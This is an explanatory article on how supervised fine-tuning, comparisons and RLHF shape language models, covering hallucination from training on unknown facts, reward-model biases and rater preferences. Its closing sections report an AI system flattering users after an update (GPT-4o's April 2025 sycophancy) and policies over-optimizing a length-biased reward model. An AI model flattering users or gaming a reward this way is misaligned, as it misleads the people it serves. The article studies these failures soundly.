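Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, argue that supervised fine-tuning is already a form of inverse reinforcement learning. A language model computes a number for each possible next token, called a logit, and turns these numbers into probabilities. If $s$ is the text so far and $Q(s,a)$ is the logit of token $a$, then

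$$\pi(a\mid s)=e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)},\qquad V(s)=\ln\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}.$$

Maximum-entropy theory uses the same formula for a person's choices, with $Q(s,a)$ as the value of choosing $a$. That value consists of the immediate reward $r(s,a)$ and the value of the situation that follows, $V(s')$, where $s'$ is the text with $a$ added. Substituting $Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+V(s')$ and taking logarithms gives

$$r(s,a)=\ln\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-V(s').$$

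A developer can therefore use an SFT model to compute a reward for every token. Li and colleagues also proved that IQ-Learn, an existing inverse reinforcement learning method, has the same objective as supervised fine-tuning when applied to text. IQ-Learn's objective adds up $Q(s,a)-V(s')$ along each demonstration and subtracts the value of the prompt. The values of neighboring positions cancel, leaving the logarithm of the demonstration's probability, which is what supervised fine-tuning maximizes.

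The proof assumes that choosing a token only adds it to the text. This is true within one answer but not across a conversation, where the user's reply also changes the text. The proof also gives rewards late in the answer the same weight as early ones and puts no extra penalty on the reward function. By a second theorem, the recovered reward is accurate if the model imitates the demonstrators accurately, but this theorem requires a strongly convex penalty on the reward, so the two theorems cover different versions of the problem.

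The recovered reward is also not unique. An appendix to the paper shows that adding $F(s')-F(s)$ to every token's reward, for any function $F$ of the text, leaves the best policy unchanged. Suppose the two words of "By rocket" have rewards of 1 and 2. If $F$ is 2 after "By" and zero before and after the answer, the rewards become 3 and 0. The total reward and the demonstrations stay the same, so the demonstrations cannot show how much of the reward belongs to each word.

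There is a deeper problem with reading this reward as a measure of what users want. Adding it up over a whole answer makes the intermediate values cancel again, which leaves

$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)=\ln\pi(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt})+V(\text{prompt}).$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so the recovered reward ranks answers by how likely the SFT model is to write them. For the wine stain, "Use a stain remover" gets a reward 0.85 higher than the steps because labelers wrote it more often. This reward is correct if labelers' choices depend only on the quality of the answers. If haste or a shared misunderstanding also affects their choices, it affects the reward too.

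Li and colleagues used a modified reward to train the SFT model further. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so a model that simply maximized the sum would favor very short answers. They avoided this by comparing the SFT model with a copy saved halfway through its training:

$$\hat r(s,a)=\ln\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a\mid s)-\ln\pi_{\text{half}}(a\mid s).$$

A token gets a positive reward if the second half of training made it more probable. In one example, a worker earns $10 an hour, and 1.2 times as much for five hours of overtime. Changing the 1.2 in a correct solution to 2.2 gave the wrong digit a low reward and hardly changed the rewards for most of the other tokens. Scoring each token is more precise than giving the whole solution a single score, and these rewards came from demonstrations alone.

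For the main experiments, the team fine-tuned four base models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 demonstrations, then ran reinforcement learning on the same prompts with the recovered reward. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o on three sets of prompts, the new models beat the SFT models 55 to 67 percent of the time. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, rose by 0.2 to 0.5 on a ten-point scale. Without the halfway copy as a baseline, nearly all the models were worse than the SFT models, winning only 40 to 51 percent of comparisons.

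These results show that the usual way of using an SFT model leaves something in the demonstrations unused. The improvement held at several sampling temperatures, so it isn't only the effect of favoring probable tokens. But language models had written the demonstrations and another language model judged the answers, so no person's preferences entered the experiment directly. Model judges also tend to rate the style of model-written text highly.

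The reward also amplifies the labelers' tendencies. Suppose the second half of training raises the probability of "Use a stain remover" from 0.6 to 0.7 and lowers the probability of the steps from 0.4 to 0.3. The stain-remover answer then gets a reward of 0.15 and the steps get −0.29, so reinforcement learning will make the worse answer even more common. If most labelers had written out the steps, the same procedure would have helped users.

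## Demonstrations that state facts the model does not know

A correct demonstration can still teach a model to guess. For example, a user might ask for the name of the *Star Wars* spin-off film about Han Solo, and the labeler might write "Solo". A base model that never learned the title cannot work it out, but training still pushes it to name a film.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a 2023 talk at Berkeley. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, he compared a base model's knowledge to a graph of linked facts, and fine-tuning to learning how to turn that graph into answers. If the graph already links *Star Wars* to science fiction, a demonstration that gives the genre teaches the model to report what it knows. If the graph doesn't contain the title "Solo", a demonstration about it teaches the model to answer without knowing. Leo Gao had already explained the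 same problem in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) by noting that the person giving the demonstration may know more than the model.

Labelers already have to guess what the user wants. If Schulman's argument is right, they would also need to know what the model knows, which they have no way to see.

### One question, four cases

A labeler who can't name the film might write "I don't know" instead. There are four cases, depending on whether the labeler gives the title and whether the model knows it, meaning the model can produce it when suitably prompted. The last column is based on 100 hypothetical questions of this kind.

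| Does the model know? | Labeler writes | What training encourages | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | "Solo" | Recalling a fact and stating it | 57 |
| Yes | "I don't know" | Withholding a fact | 3 |
| No | "Solo" | Guessing | 30 |
| No | "I don't know" | Admitting ignorance | 10 |

Suppose the model can tell which facts it knows and imitates the labelers perfectly. It will then guess at 75 percent of the questions it can't answer (30 of 40) and withhold 5 percent of the answers it has (3 of 60). Both rates depend on what the labelers know. If more diligent labelers look everything up and answer all 100 questions, the model will guess more often, at all 40 of the questions it can't answer.

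*Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023) sets out Schulman's argument at greater length and applies it to models trained on another model's answers. The teacher and the student know different facts, so the student learns to make up some answers and may learn to abstain on questions it could have answered. Schulman predicted that models like Alpaca would make up more facts for this reason. Alpaca's developers found that it made up facts more often than its teacher, although a smaller model would probably do so anyway.

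In the third case, the model might memorize "Solo" as the answer to that one question. Goldberg considers this harmless but useless, because developers want a model to apply what it learns to new questions, and here that would mean making things up. A reader of the post objected that training all of a model's parameters could teach it the missing fact, as pretraining does.

### What happened when a model learned new facts

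Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on a base model from Google's PaLM 2 family, using short factual questions built from Wikidata, a public database. To work out which answers the model already knew, they first wrote ten prompts for each question, each starting with four example questions and answers. They collected one answer per prompt at temperature 0 and 16 more at temperature 0.5, which gave 170 answers for each question, and used these to sort the questions into four categories.

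| Category | Correct at temperature 0 | Correct at temperature 0.5 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always | Any | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| Maybe known | Sometimes | Any | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| Weakly known | Never | Sometimes | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
| Unknown | Never | Never | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

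About a third of the questions were unknown to the model. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions with correct answers, changing only the mix of categories. The test questions concerned other people and places, so the new facts could not help the model answer them.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when it had learned most of the known examples and only a small share of the unknown ones. The researchers kept training for 50 epochs, by which time the model answered every training question correctly. The table shows how this affected its test accuracy.

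| Training examples | Accuracy at the best epoch | Accuracy after 50 epochs | Accuracy on highly known questions after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 95.5% |

After learning 6,142 unknown facts, the model missed 44 percent of the test questions that it had originally answered correctly with every prompt. At the best epoch, it had missed about 4 percent of them. The objection to Goldberg was therefore partly right, since fine-tuning can add facts, but here the model lost many others as it learned them.

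Unknown examples did little harm until the model had learned them. When Gekhman and colleagues removed them from mixed sets, accuracy at the best epoch hardly changed, but accuracy after 50 epochs was much higher. A simple equation described most of the variation across their runs:

$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,k-8.3\,u.$$

Here $k$ is the share of the training set consisting of known examples the model has learned, and $u$ is the share consisting of unknown examples it has learned. Each 0.1 increase in $u$ is associated with a loss of about 0.8 points.

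The best training examples were "maybe known" facts, which the model only sometimes got right. Models trained on these facts answered 69.9 percent of the "maybe known" test questions correctly, compared with 60.1 percent for models trained on "highly known" facts. Gekhman and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning teaches more than style, because the choice of examples affected how well the model used knowledge it already had.

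### Guessing or forgetting

The experiment doesn't quite test Schulman's argument, which is about questions the model can't answer. Gekhman and colleagues measured mistakes on questions the model could answer before fine-tuning. They count such a mistake as a hallucination whether the model has lost the fact or still has it but gives a different answer.

They favor the first explanation because training on unknown answers to "Where is this place?" also lowered accuracy on other kinds of question, such as "Who founded this company?", which were absent from the training sets. The drop could come from a habit of answering without knowledge. It could also come from forgetting, if storing thousands of new facts requires larger changes to the parameters and these overwrite old facts of every kind. Models that trained for 50 epochs on known facts lost very little accuracy, so long training alone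 wasn't the cause. Researchers still study forgetting, and *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) includes a mathematical "forgetting law".

Gekhman and colleagues describe another experiment that supports this more directly. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), Katie Kang, Eric Wallace and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model's responses to unfamiliar questions resemble the responses in the training examples that were unfamiliar to it. If those examples gave confident answers, the model will also answer unfamiliar questions confidently.

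### Invented content in InstructGPT

OpenAI's results seem at first to contradict Schulman, a researcher on InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers check answers to tasks such as summarization, where the prompt contains everything the answer needs. GPT-3 added information that wasn't in the prompt 41 percent of the time, and InstructGPT did so 21 percent of the time. OpenAI's announcement gives a lower figure for InstructGPT and a separate one for the SFT model, along with scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods.

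| | GPT-3 | SFT model | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with invented content (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

The SFT model invented content less than half as often as the model trained further with reinforcement learning. Another reader of Goldberg's post cited this as a reason to doubt the whole argument. A third replied that the figures combine models of different sizes, and that the SFT model invented content less often only at the largest size.

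The result counts less against Schulman's argument than it seems to. When a labeler summarizes an article, both the labeler and the model have the text, so the summary need not contain anything missing from the model's input. The argument gives no reason to expect harm from such demonstrations, and Goldberg limits it to questions that a model has to answer from its own knowledge. TruthfulQA is closer to that case, and imitation did not improve the score there at all. The score doubled only after reinforcement learning. But TruthfulQA mostly tests whether a model repeats popular mistakes, and a model can repeat them even when it knows the truth.

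The figures do count against a broader conclusion people sometimes draw from Schulman's talk, that imitation makes models invent things and reinforcement learning stops them. When models worked from supplied texts, imitation removed most of the invention and reinforcement learning brought some of it back.

### Guessing that starts in pretraining

GPT-3's 41 percent also shows that a model can make things up before it is trained on any demonstrations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) traces this to pretraining and shows that the training objectives would produce errors even if the training text contained none.

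Their opening example is a question about Adam Kalai's own birthday. A person's birthday cannot be worked out from their name, so a model that hasn't learned his can at best spread its probability over plausible dates, nearly all of them wrong. When the researchers asked three popular language models for the title of his dissertation, none gave the right title or year. The analysis does not depend on next-token prediction or a particular network architecture, and it also covers models that reason at length or search for information.

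Kalai and colleagues also blame tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such tests, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it, so developers who use them to choose between models will keep choosing the ones that guess. If they are right, changing the demonstrations would remove only one of several causes.

### Fitting demonstrations to the model's knowledge

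The simplest remedies, which follow from Gekhman and colleagues' results, are to stop training early, before the model learns the unknown facts, or to remove the examples that state them. Stopping early is harder when a training set mixes many kinds of task, because each may have a different best stopping point. Gekhman and colleagues report that Meta used findings like these for its Llama 3 models, choosing examples that fit what the model had learned in pretraining.

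Removing unknown facts from the demonstrations protects the facts a model already has, but it doesn't teach the model to say when it doesn't know, because every remaining demonstration still gives an answer. Gekhman and colleagues therefore tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", in a training set where half the examples were unknown. Accuracy on the questions the model did answer rose from 43.0 to 61.8 percent and stayed there through 50 epochs.

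| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers, best epoch | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts, best epoch | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| Original answers, 50 epochs | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts, 50 epochs | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

At the best epoch, the new labels cut wrong answers by more than half, but they also lost about seven right answers in every hundred. The model therefore still withheld some right answers, even though the researchers, unlike a labeler, had checked what it knew.

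A test that counts only right answers would rank the guessing model first, 43 to 36, as Kalai and colleagues' point about grading implies. If each wrong answer instead costs $\lambda$ points, the model that abstains comes out ahead once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.19. In general, a model that is right with probability $p$ should answer only if

$$p-\lambda(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

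With $\lambda=3$, the model should answer only when it is at least 75 percent sure. The right $\lambda$ depends on the user, because a wrong guess is harmless in a pub quiz but could do serious harm to someone checking a drug dose.

Schulman proposed using demonstrations to show a model how to express uncertainty, challenge a false premise or admit a mistake, and then using reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so. This requires the model to have some sense of what it knows, and he said models do seem able to estimate this for simple questions. Ouyang and colleagues saw something similar on TruthfulQA. When they told models to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, the ones trained with reinforcement learning tended to do that rather than state a falsehood, and were better at this than GPT-3. Goldberg also puts the demonstrations first, so that the model produces some "I don't know"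 answers for reinforcement learning to reward, but warns that either kind of training could make it give them too often.

A developer can avoid the sorting by having the base model write the demonstrations, since it can hardly state facts it doesn't know. *FLAME*, a 2024 paper by Lin, Gao and colleagues on making alignment more factual, found that ordinary fine-tuning often leads a model to produce more false claims, and that training on unfamiliar knowledge contributes to this. Gekhman and colleagues describe the experiment as comparing two models, one trained on text the pretrained model wrote unaided and the other on text it wrote with the help of retrieved documents. The second was less factual, even though its training text had better sources. The base model's own answers will also contain some errors, so using them exchanges one kind of mistake for another.

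Another option is to put the missing fact in the prompt. If a labeler needed a web page to answer the Han Solo question, the developer can include that page in the demonstration, so that the model learns to find the answer there. Schulman also recommended teaching models to look up and cite sources. The model then answers from a supplied text rather than from memory, and imitation did well on such tasks in OpenAI's tests.

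Checking the demonstrations for InstructGPT's 12,725 prompts this way would mean asking a model about each prompt 170 times, which comes to over two million answers. The developer would have to repeat the work for every new base model, because each knows different facts. The method also needs short answers that a program can mark as right or wrong. A labeler's three-paragraph answer about heart disease may contain twenty claims, of which the model knows seventeen. Gekhman and colleagues leave sorting such answers to later work.

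## What comparisons add to demonstrations, and what they leave unsolved

Judging an answer is often easier than writing one. A labeler who could not write three accurate paragraphs about heart disease may still notice that one of two answers contradicts itself or ignores half the question. Comparisons let a developer make use of this difference, which *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) calls a generation-verification gap.

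### What a comparison tells the model

Comparisons remove one reason for poor demonstrations, the effort of writing. Suppose a labeler has to choose between "Use a stain remover" and step-by-step instructions for getting wine out of a shirt. Both answers are already written, so a labeler who would have written the short one to save time only has to read the instructions to choose them.

A comparison also includes an answer the labeler rejected. The three labelers who would soften the woman's email wrote identical demonstrations, although they disagreed about what to do if softening wasn't possible. Asking each of them to choose between the shortened email and the unchanged one would reveal the disagreement.

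The reward model turns such choices into scores. It usually assumes that a labeler prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1\text{ beats }y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}},$$

where $r$ is the score. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. Training adjusts the scores to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. If the steps score 0.9 and the stain remover 0.4, the formula predicts that labelers will choose the steps 62 percent of the time. That prediction doesn't depend on how many labelers would have written each answer, so the 70 percent who wrote "Use a stain remover" no longer decide which answer is better.

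Their habit still affects the final model, because reinforcement learning starts from the SFT model and uses a KL penalty to keep the policy close to it. The table uses the formula for the best policy under that penalty, assuming the reward model has learned users' values of 0.9 and 0.4 exactly.

| Training | Probability that the model gives the steps | Average value to users |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 30% | 0.55 |
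| β = 1 | 41% | 0.61 |
| β = 0.5 | 54% | 0.67 |
| β = 0.25 | 76% | 0.78 |
| β = 0.1 | 98% | 0.89 |

A developer can get a similar result without reinforcement learning by sampling several answers from the SFT model and keeping the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N sampling. With four samples, the chance that at least one gives the steps is $1-0.7^4$, which is also 76 percent. The drawback is that the model has to write four answers for each one it returns.

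Neither demonstrations nor comparisons help with steps that never appear in the answers labelers write or rank. A labeler writing a demonstration can introduce an answer that the model would never have produced, whereas comparisons rank only the answers that labelers see.

### Tests on summaries and customers' requests

In the summarization experiment by Stiennon and colleagues, a small model trained on comparisons did better than an imitation model ten times larger. A model with 6.7 billion parameters, also trained on comparisons, did better still. Its summaries were longer than the ones Reddit users had written, but after the team corrected for length, labelers still preferred them about 65 percent of the time. Length accounted for about a third of the model's advantage over an imitation model of the same size. Its summaries improved most in how much of the important information they covered.

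The feedback model also did better on a task it had not been trained for. Labelers gave its summaries of news articles an average of 5.25 out of 7, compared with 4.41 for the imitation model trained on the same Reddit posts. A model trained to imitate news summaries scored 5.40, but its summaries averaged 300 characters, compared with 175.

The demonstrations were summaries that Reddit users had happened to write, while the team's roughly 65,000 comparisons took trained labelers thousands of hours. Some of the gain may therefore come from more careful work, so these results don't show that an hour of comparing teaches a model more than an hour of writing. Stiennon and colleagues say that a fair test would have needed a similar amount of labelers' time spent on high-quality demonstrations, which they could not afford.

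Judging was not always easy either. Before seeing a post, labelers wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities. Researchers still agreed with one another only about 65 percent of the time on the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries from the same feedback model. They agreed about 95 percent of the time on comparisons they had discussed. As a model improves, its answers become more alike in quality, which makes them harder to judge.

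Ouyang and colleagues also found a benefit from training on comparisons. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model of the same size 73 percent of the time.

This test has a similar problem, because InstructGPT had trained on more human work and many more real requests than the SFT model. The 73 percent figure measures the combined value of all these additions.

Askell and colleagues tested comparisons separately from reinforcement learning. They trained models either to imitate good answers or to tell better answers from worse ones, then measured accuracy on tasks such as picking the better of two summaries. Training on comparisons worked much better than imitation when answers could be ranked by quality, as summaries can, and its advantage tended to grow with model size. The two methods did about equally well when an answer was either right or wrong, as with code that passes or fails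 its tests.

A plausible reason is that when a task has only two outcomes, a correct program already shows most of what there is to learn, whereas a good summary doesn't show how much worse a slightly vaguer one would be. Most requests to an assistant resemble the summaries in this respect. The experiment tested whether models could recognize good answers, not whether they could write them, but Askell and colleagues expected reinforcement learning to improve roughly in line with the ability to recognize them.

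They also needed fewer comparisons from paid labelers. Before training on labelers' preferences, they trained the model on public data such as votes on Stack Exchange answers and Wikipedia edits reverted as vandalism. This extra stage made large models more accurate when only 500 or 5,000 labeled pairs were available. Some Stack Exchange voters came to the page with the same problem, so their votes may reflect what users want better than a labeler's guess does.

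### Human preferences or the model's own answers

RLHF differs from supervised fine-tuning in two ways. The model learns from judgments of answers, and it learns from answers that it has just written itself, which researchers call on-policy data. Other methods have only one of these features or replace the human judge.

| Method | Who judges the answers | Does the model train on its own new answers? |
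|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Nobody | No |
| DPO on a fixed set of comparisons | Labelers | No |
| RLHF | A reward model trained on labelers' choices | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning with a checker | A program | Yes |

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), the best-known recent comparison of imitation with reinforcement learning, scored answers with a program. It trained models on an arithmetic card game and on a navigation task with street images, then changed the rules or the images. Models trained with reinforcement learning coped with the changes, while models trained by imitation tended to keep applying the rules from training. The researchers ran reinforcement learning only after a round of supervised fine-tuning, which they found was still needed to stabilize the format of the model's answers.

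This is evidence that practice with a reliable judge helps. It is weak evidence about human preferences, because no person compared any answers. A labeler who misreads emails would give a model worse feedback than a program that checks arithmetic.

The advantage over imitation may also depend on the demonstrations. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a later study of models that handle both images and text, notes that small models trained on a stronger model's answers can reason better than models trained with reinforcement learning. It accepts that supervised fine-tuning generalizes less well and proposes filtering the training data to narrow the gap. If filtering works, part of the difference comes from which examples developers choose for training.

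Reinforcement learning on a model's own answers also causes less forgetting than fine-tuning on demonstrations. *RL's Razor* (Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal, 2025) addresses why. One possible reason is that the model already gives its own answers some probability, so reinforcing them requires only small changes. A demonstration may contain text to which the model gives very low probability, and learning it may disturb more of what the model learned before. Gekhman and colleagues' model lost old facts in this or a similar way when it memorized thousands of new ones.

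It is harder to explain why a model's own answers should help when the judgments come from labelers. Swamy and colleagues point out that sampling an answer from a model adds no information about what people prefer. That information is all in the comparisons, and turning them into a reward model can lose some of it but can't add any. A developer might therefore expect to do at least as well by training on the comparisons directly, as DPO does.

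Swamy and colleagues proved that the two approaches give the same result under ideal conditions. A simplified version leaves out the SFT model. Any policy $\pi$ can serve as a reward model if an answer's reward is the logarithm of its probability:

$$r(y)=\ln\pi(y\mid x).$$

Direct training looks for the policy whose rewards best predict the labelers' choices. The two-stage method finds the same rewards, then looks for the policy that maximizes reward plus a bonus for varied answers. That policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, which is $\pi(y\mid x)$, so the second stage only recovers the policy that direct training already found.

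A second proof concerns SPIN, a method that needs no comparisons from labelers. It treats each demonstration as better than an answer the model has written to the same prompt. In a simple version of SPIN, the average update is exactly the same as in supervised fine-tuning. The model's own answers contribute nothing on average, because

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\nabla\ln\pi(y\mid x)=\nabla\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)=\nabla 1=0.$$

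Here $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. Pushing down every answer in proportion to how often the model gives it has no net effect, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Learning from practice therefore requires a judge that rates some of the model's answers differently from others.

In practice, two-stage training with new answers usually beats direct training on fixed comparisons. Swamy and colleagues studied this on the summarization task that Stiennon and colleagues had used. They used the DPO algorithm for both methods and started from the same SFT model, so a difference in algorithms could not explain the results. They report evidence against several common explanations, including that two-stage training stays closer to the starting model. They also doubt that two-stage training wins because the model learns to recover from its mistakes, since a language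 model ordinarily can't delete what it has written.

Swamy and colleagues favor an explanation called the generation-verification gap. A rule for recognizing a good summary may be much simpler than a rule for writing one, so a reward model can learn it from fewer comparisons. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that do well by that simple rule, while direct training has to search a far larger set. Swamy and colleagues say they found the least evidence against this explanation, which is weaker than proving it.

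The results from best-of-N sampling fit this account. Stiennon and colleagues found that when best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning reached the same average reward, labelers judged their summaries to be about equally good. Best-of-N sampling doesn't train the model that writes the summaries, so the benefit in that experiment must have come from using a learned reward model to choose among them.

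### How far to trust the reward model

To see how far a policy can safely move from the SFT model, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with progressively weaker KL penalties. At first labelers liked the summaries more. As the penalty weakened further, the reward model's scores kept rising, but labelers liked the summaries less.

The reward model learned a good deal about quality. When labelers made small edits to improve a summary, the larger reward model preferred the edited version 83 percent of the time, about as often as other people did (84 percent). It also gave lower scores to summaries that swapped the roles of the people in a story. But it was biased toward length. When an improvement made the summary shorter, the reward model preferred it only 63 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for people. Enough reinforcement learning against such a model will train a policy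 to write long summaries.

On pairs of summaries from the feedback models, ranking by the SFT model's probabilities matched labelers' preferences no more than half the time, while the reward model matched them 62 percent of the time. This is a problem for attempts to recover a reward from an SFT model, because an answer's probability may be almost unrelated to its quality once all the candidates are fairly good.

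### What raters reward

Comparisons can correct for labelers' haste, but not for a misunderstanding they share. Suppose the labelers, who still don't know who sent the prompt, think that people with a wine stain want a quick answer, and so value the stain remover at 0.9 and the steps at 0.4. With $\beta$ at 0.25, the probability of the steps falls from 30 percent to 5 percent. Reinforcement learning makes the model more consistent whether or not the labelers are right about users, and the comparisons don't show which is the case.

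Labelers also reward whatever their instructions tell them to value, which may explain InstructGPT's hedging about the cannonball and the pumpkin. The model could hedge and still accept a false premise. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories that "some experts" supposedly held, then added that no hard scientific evidence supported them. Ouyang and colleagues attribute such errors to a shortage of training prompts with false premises.

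Other raters favor confidence. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowd workers check 900 texts, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, for ten kinds of error. A different group rated the same texts for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, much more than factual errors or misstatements of the source did.

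To test the effect of tone, the researchers told models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. They carefully checked a sample of the answers and compared their results with the crowd workers'. The crowd workers missed some factual errors, and missed more in assertive answers. They thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Across all the answers, assertiveness and rated quality were correlated at 0.68. This doesn't prove that raters reward assertiveness for its own sake, since better answers may also sound more confident.

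The researchers knew what they expected to find when they did their own checks, and they describe the checks as a useful estimate rather than an unbiased standard. But another part of the study supports their view that a rater's general impression of an answer affects judgments of its accuracy. The researchers sometimes showed raters answers that belonged to different prompts. Raters marked these answers down for factual errors as well as for irrelevance, even though the instructions told them to judge the facts independently of the prompt.

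At the same rated quality, Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models in the study. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness. The models also differed in their data and developers, so RLHF may not be the cause. InstructGPT's hedging shows that human feedback can also make a model less assertive when labelers have instructions to reward caution.

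A labeler's choice may also depend on how capable they think the model is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested this with videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video. All three groups then compared pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, faster in one and more cautiously in the other.

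People who had seen the crash chose the cautious clip more often than people who had seen good driving. The effect was small but statistically significant (p = 0.015). Neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. The analysis covered 138 of the 259 participants and only the answers they were extremely confident about, so the result needs repeating.

The researchers also trained a simulated agent to cross a grid with cliffs, using the choices of a simulated labeler. When the agent moved at random half the time, its average return was higher if the labeler knew this (−7.36) than if the labeler thought it always moved as intended (−8.45). The mistaken labeler preferred short routes along the cliff, and the agent kept falling off. An accurate belief gave the best result at three of the four levels of randomness.

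The study did not include language models, but a similar problem could arise with them. Suppose one answer gives a drug dose and another tells the user to check with a pharmacist. A labeler who thinks the model usually gets doses right may prefer the first, and one who has seen it make mistakes may prefer the second. The better choice depends on how often the model will be right after training, which neither labeler knows. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing labelers a representative sample of the system's current behavior before they start.

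### Approval and benefit

Asking users directly means labelers don't have to guess what they want. ChatGPT has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for this under each answer. But users press them right after reading the answer, often before they know whether it helped. If the assistant tells the woman that her email is perfect, she may give the answer a thumbs-up and send the email. If she learns the next day that the client was offended, she is unlikely to go back and change her rating.

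OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. After the update, the model flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions, which researchers call sycophancy. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's account.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company also says user feedback can favor agreeable answers.

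A small calculation shows how changes can pass one at a time and fail together. Suppose the main reward values honest advice 0.6 more than flattery, while users' ratings value flattery 1 more than honest advice. If the ratings have a weight of $w$ and the main reward has the rest, flattery earns more when

$$w>0.6\,(1-w),\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad w>0.375.$$

If three changes each shifted 0.15 of the weight to users' approval, any one or two would be harmless, but all three would not be, because they would bring the weight on approval to 0.45.

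OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good before release, but none of them measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, but some of the company's expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

The release finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. In a shorter note, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

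This account is OpenAI's own early assessment, and the company has not published an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. The trial is still informative because it relied on actual users instead of labelers, and its result was misleading. A developer could eliminate the gap between labelers and users and still train a model that pleases people without helping them.

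Paid labelers can reward flattery too. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people and the reward models trained on their choices sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user to a truthful one. In 2026, Shapira, Benade and Procaccia at Harvard analyzed how RLHF amplifies this bias in the comparisons and derived a correction that lowers the reward for unwarranted agreement.

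Whole conversations offer richer evidence than ratings. When the woman writes "no, I meant less harsh", a developer can treat the exchange as a comparison in which she preferred the softer second email to the abrupt first one. But many users leave without saying anything. A developer can't easily tell whether they were satisfied, since OpenAI's annotators hardly agreed about satisfaction even when they could read the user's next message.

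Learning about each user over many conversations could resolve some ambiguous requests, because an assistant that remembers the woman's worry about sounding rude could soften her emails. Such personalization could also make flattery worse. OpenAI saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user increased the effects of sycophancy, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly. Researchers at MIT reported in 2026 that personalization can make assistants more sycophantic about users' feelings and personal decisions.

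Demonstrations can fix some of this. In 2023, Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind fine-tuned models on artificial examples that taught them not to agree with a user's false statements. The models became less sycophantic on new prompts and did about as well as before on general tests. Such examples are easy to write when a program can tell which statements are false. For the woman's email, a labeler would again have to decide whether she needs to hear that it sounds rude.
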